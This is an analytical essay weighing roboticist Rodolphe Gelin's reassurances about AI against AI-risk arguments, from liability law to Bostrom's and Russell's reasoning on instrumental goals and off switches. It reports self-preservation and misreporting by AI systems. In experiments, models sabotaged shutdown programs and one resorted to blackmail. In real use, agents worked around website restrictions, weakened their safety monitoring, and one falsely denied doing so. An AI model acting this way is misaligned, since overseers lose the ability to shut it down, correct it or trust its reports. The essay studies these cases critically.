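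The 2016 book places liability for a robot's accidents on people and treats the robot as property. Dolbeau-Bandin explains that a robot is legally a good, like a computer or a car. Gelin and Guilhem allowed for special rules where a technology needed them. Drones already had some, and a French law of August 2015 let companies test partly or fully self-driving cars, while leaving room for a suitable system of liability.

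Some people doubted that ordinary property law would be enough. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. This could help victims, who might struggle to prove which of many people was at fault. But a robot has no money unless somebody gives it some, and a manufacturer could use the robot's legal status to avoid liability.

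The law has since moved closer to Gelin and Guilhem's view. A French order of April 2021 relieves the driver of criminal responsibility while an automated system is properly in control of the car, and can make the manufacturer answer for the system's faults instead. A 2024 EU directive on defective products, due to cover goods sold after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. It also allows a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. These rules deal with much of the problem that electronic persons were supposed to solve, without making the machine a legal person.

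At a conference in Paris in September 2024, Gelin said that Renault had automatic emergency braking before the EU's AI Act existed, and that a review found its processes already met many of the Act's requirements. According to Artefact's *AI for Industry Summit* (2024), Renault now uses the Act to check further that its AI is reliable when it takes control of a vehicle. Gelin also described software from the Confiance.ai programme that assesses data quality, removes bias and tests whether a system is accurate and robust. Renault hopes such tools will save time and money by reducing the testing it needs on real roads.

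The braking system shows why this is difficult. If it reacts too readily, the car may stop for a shadow and be hit by the driver behind. If engineers make it less sensitive, it may miss a pedestrian. They can test for both errors on thousands of recorded or artificial scenes, but the reliability of the results depends on which scenes they choose. Drivers who have seen the system work may also pay less attention to the road, which tests of the software alone will not reveal.

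*Generative AI*, a set of Renault slides from July 2023, lists uncontrolled answers, uncontrollable uses and the effect on the environment as risks. The slides have no named author, so the list may not reflect Gelin's own views. In the undated company article, Gelin said that everyone at Renault who has to do AI should do it, "as long as they do it well".

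## How does Gelin's position stand up to the case made by AI-risk advocates?

AI-risk advocates' main argument is about capable machines that pursue a goal, whether or not they are hostile. Gelin has not answered it in public, but his 2016 book with Guilhem does classify some of the people who worry about AI. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, the book lists transhumanists, posthumanists (who expect people to merge with technology) and extropians (who hope technology will make people immortal) among AI's enthusiasts. It lists neo-Luddites, who consider technical progress dangerous to people and the environment, among the opponents, and the Future of Life Institute among the moderates. The institute asks who could access, modify, maintain or destroy an AI, and which tasks people should give it.

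The institute has since called for much stronger measures. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of deep learning, signed it. "Moderate" no longer describes the institute well, though the ban would not affect household robots or emergency braking.

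In his known public remarks since 2023, Gelin has not discussed superintelligence or loss of control. According to Artefact, he spoke at a September 2024 panel about factory inspection, truck routes and the need to organise data before using AI. Renault Group's undated article dismisses the idea of "sentient machines with free-will" that might annihilate us, but the company wrote that sentence and did not attribute it to Gelin. This comparison therefore uses the views he expressed up to 2020, and he may have changed his mind since.

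### Danger without hostility

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sets out the argument. He argues that a very capable system could in principle have almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, prevents changes to its goal, becomes more capable, and acquires more energy, money and computers. A system that plans well will find these steps, whether or not it feels anything. People could get hurt because they are in the way or because they need the same resources.

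In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, as Russell puts it, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

For example, suppose the robot's program scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves its switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, there is a 1% chance that the tampering breaks something and the coffee doesn't arrive, so its expected score is 0.99. A program that chooses the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch. It does this even though it gets no points for survival, and once the coffee arrives, staying switched on no longer affects its score.

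The owner could add a rule against touching the switch. The robot might then choose a route where nobody can reach it, or lock a door behind it. Russell doubts that people could foresee every such loophole if the machine were more intelligent than they are.

Even a chess machine, the example Gelin gave Reese, takes useful steps that nobody asked for. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, with only the results of the games as feedback. Nobody told it queens were valuable, but it learned to protect its queen because a player who loses the queen usually loses the game. It does not protect its off switch, because it has no information about anything except the board. Russell's argument applies only to a machine that can take its off switch into account and do something about it. Nao could not do this, but an AI agent, a program that uses a computer's tools to carry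 out long tasks by itself, sometimes can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the most extreme conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They argue that training gives an AI goals that only loosely resemble what its makers wanted, a mismatch researchers call misalignment.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar case in an interview that Storchan (2026) annotated in *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*. He said a superintelligence would harm people out of indifference, not hatred. It might, for example, cool the planet because its computers ran better in the cold. He admitted that such scenarios are not based on anything and only illustrate its lack of concern for people. When the interviewers asked why nobody could write the preservation of humanity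 into the system's code, he replied that people train these models rather than code them.

### What is left of Gelin's argument

Most of what Gelin said about consciousness is compatible with this. Bostrom and Russell do not claim that faster computers will become conscious. They would agree that a robot has no reason to hate anyone and that its goals come from people, at least indirectly.

But their argument removes much of the reassurance. The coffee robot has no hostile will, and its owner chose its goal, yet it resists its owner. Gelin and Guilhem may well be right that AI will probably never have a hostile will, but people might still be unable to stop a capable machine that was pursuing the wrong goal.

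In a more recent French discussion, *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) argue that an AI as general as human intelligence would need some autonomy, meaning the ability to set its own goals, and that such an AI may never arrive. The coffee robot does not need this ability, because it only has to work out the intermediate steps towards a goal someone else gave it. Andler and Khamassi also distinguish a synthetic version of human intelligence, with consciousness and understanding, from a substitute that only solves the same problems. A substitute may outperform people in some areas, as chess programs do. Bostrom's argument requires only a substitute that is good at a great many things.

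A defender of Gelin could reply that Bostrom overstates how similarly agents with different goals would behave. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to keep the same desires, leave less to chance and keep its options open, but he found no general tendency to seek resources or improve itself. He concluded that these results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

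This is a serious objection to the claim that almost any goal would be dangerous. It is less reassuring about the AI that companies build, because they do not choose its goals at random. Customers want agents that keep working on a long task and get round obstacles, and an off switch can be an obstacle. Still, an agent that avoids one interruption is far from taking over the world, and the advocates have to show that safeguards would fail at each stage in between.

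### Do designers keep control?

Gelin relied on designers to correct unwanted behaviour. Russell also thinks control depends on design, and proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out the mathematics of this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose the coffee robot puts the chance that its owner wants coffee at 70%, which would make the delivery worth 10 points. There is a 30% chance that the owner's doctor has just forbidden caffeine, in which case the coffee would do harm worth −20. (These numbers are invented too.) The robot can now compare three plans:

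- If it disables its switch and delivers the coffee anyway, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point.
- If it does nothing, it gets 0.
- If it sets off and lets the owner stop it when the coffee is unwelcome, it can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points.

The third plan is best, so this robot has a reason to leave its switch alone. The owner's decision to press it is useful information about what the owner wants. But that reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of the owner's wishes, and it may be outweighed if the owner often presses the switch by mistake. Nobody has yet shown how to build this kind of uncertainty reliably into a large language model.

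Researchers have tested whether existing models resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models interfered with the shutdown program so they could continue, sometimes even when told to allow it. One setup produced sabotage in 97% of runs. This is quite close to Russell's example, but the results changed a lot with the wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated part of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it complied every time. At least some of the resistance therefore came from conflicting instructions, which a designer can fix.

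A better-known experiment has a similar weakness. Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, from which it learned that the company would soon replace it and that an executive was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 96% of tests. Yampolskiy treats such results as proof of a survival instinct. But Storchan points out that Anthropic had deliberately left the model few ethical options, and that nobody had seen it resort to blackmail in real use.

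More recent cases happened outside fictional settings. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Eleven days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

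The milder reading is plausible, because an agent that has learned to finish its tasks may treat a safeguard like any other technical problem. But the advocates predicted this too, since the coffee robot is also over-persistent. The cases don't show that the agents wanted to survive or gain power. They also don't show how common such behaviour is, because a list of incidents doesn't include the tasks that went well or the incidents nobody noticed.

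Gelin's designers did their duty here, in that both companies found the problem and Anthropic changed its procedures. They acted after the fact, which was good enough because the agents had done little damage. The advocates worry about a system so capable that its first serious failure could not be undone. According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio argued in a French interview in January 2026 that "just unplug it" is not an adequate answer. Unplugging works well for a single robot in a living room, but it is harder for software that runs in several data centres and may be able to copy itself, especially if businesses and hospitals depend on it.

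### How near is very capable AI?

The 2016 book presents powerful robots as a remote prospect. According to Dolbeau-Bandin's review, the second chapter explains that a robot that wins at chess draws on and reproduces what already exists, and that robots depend on humans for now. Dolbeau-Bandin praises the book for putting the supposed superpower of robot intelligence into perspective, and concludes that humans are not in checkmate "pour le moment" (for the moment).

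This was a fair description of Pepper, but AI can now do much more than reproduce what exists. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

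Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and a model can practise on any number of problems. Running a company or caring for an elderly person does not provide such clear feedback. So the results refute the idea that AI only repeats what people have already done, but they do not show that AI will soon be better than people at everything.

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass humans vary widely. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that Bostrom's book cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. In April 2026, Yampolskiy expected it within one or two years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind during 2026, largely because of progress in mathematics, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every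 field by 2030. Two weeks later, in Patel's debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Laurence Devillers shares Gelin's view that machines do only what people plan, but she is more dismissive. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), she attributes the whole subject to the interests of large technology companies. These companies do benefit when investors believe their products will soon be superintelligent. But Erdil's date is later than the industry usually promises, though still within the working lives of most people now at school. Commercial motives also cannot explain why Yampolskiy, a university researcher, wants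 the companies to stop.

Robots have improved more slowly than software. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is a big step from Nao, which couldn't open a door, but it was a proof of concept. A car factory would not keep a worker who dropped or misplaced one part in 25.

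One of the better replies on Gelin's side is that a machine trying to do without people would still need them to repair power stations and make computer chips, since robots cannot yet do most of that work. The advocates answer that an AI could pay people, deceive them or wait for better robots. All three are possible, but waiting gives people time to notice, and the other two depend on many humans who might refuse or tell others.

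### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

Gelin has spent much more time on manipulation, jobs and attachment than on a takeover. Some researchers believe talk of superintelligence harms work on such problems. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter concentrated on imaginary dangers. They wanted regulators to deal with the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the world with synthetic text and images.

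The advocates can point out that many of them work on both kinds of risk. In Corinna Lathan's *Q&A* (2015), an interview for the World Economic Forum with Lathan and Russell, Russell was asked whether robots were taking over the world and answered for three timescales. For the near term he named autonomous weapons "in the hands of unpleasant humans", and he was helping to campaign for a treaty against them. For the medium term he named unemployment, and asked for better ideas than more unemployment insurance. For the long term he named superhuman AI, which would come after several breakthroughs that nobody could predict. Russell thought it was too soon to design regulations for it, but not too soon to work on keeping control.

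In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

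The experiments measured what people worry about, but a government has to divide a limited budget. A ministry that hires ten specialists to test for loss of control cannot also have them investigate hiring software. Whether that is a good use of ten salaries depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and AI researchers disagree about this. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey measures opinion and cannot establish the real probability.

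Some of the work serves both purposes. An agent that gets round a restriction on a real website is a problem for the website's owner today, and designers of more capable systems would need the same tests and monitoring that would catch it. A ban on superintelligence, however, would have drawbacks even if the danger turned out to be small. It could delay medical discoveries, or the capable household robot that Gelin spent years trying to build for elderly people.
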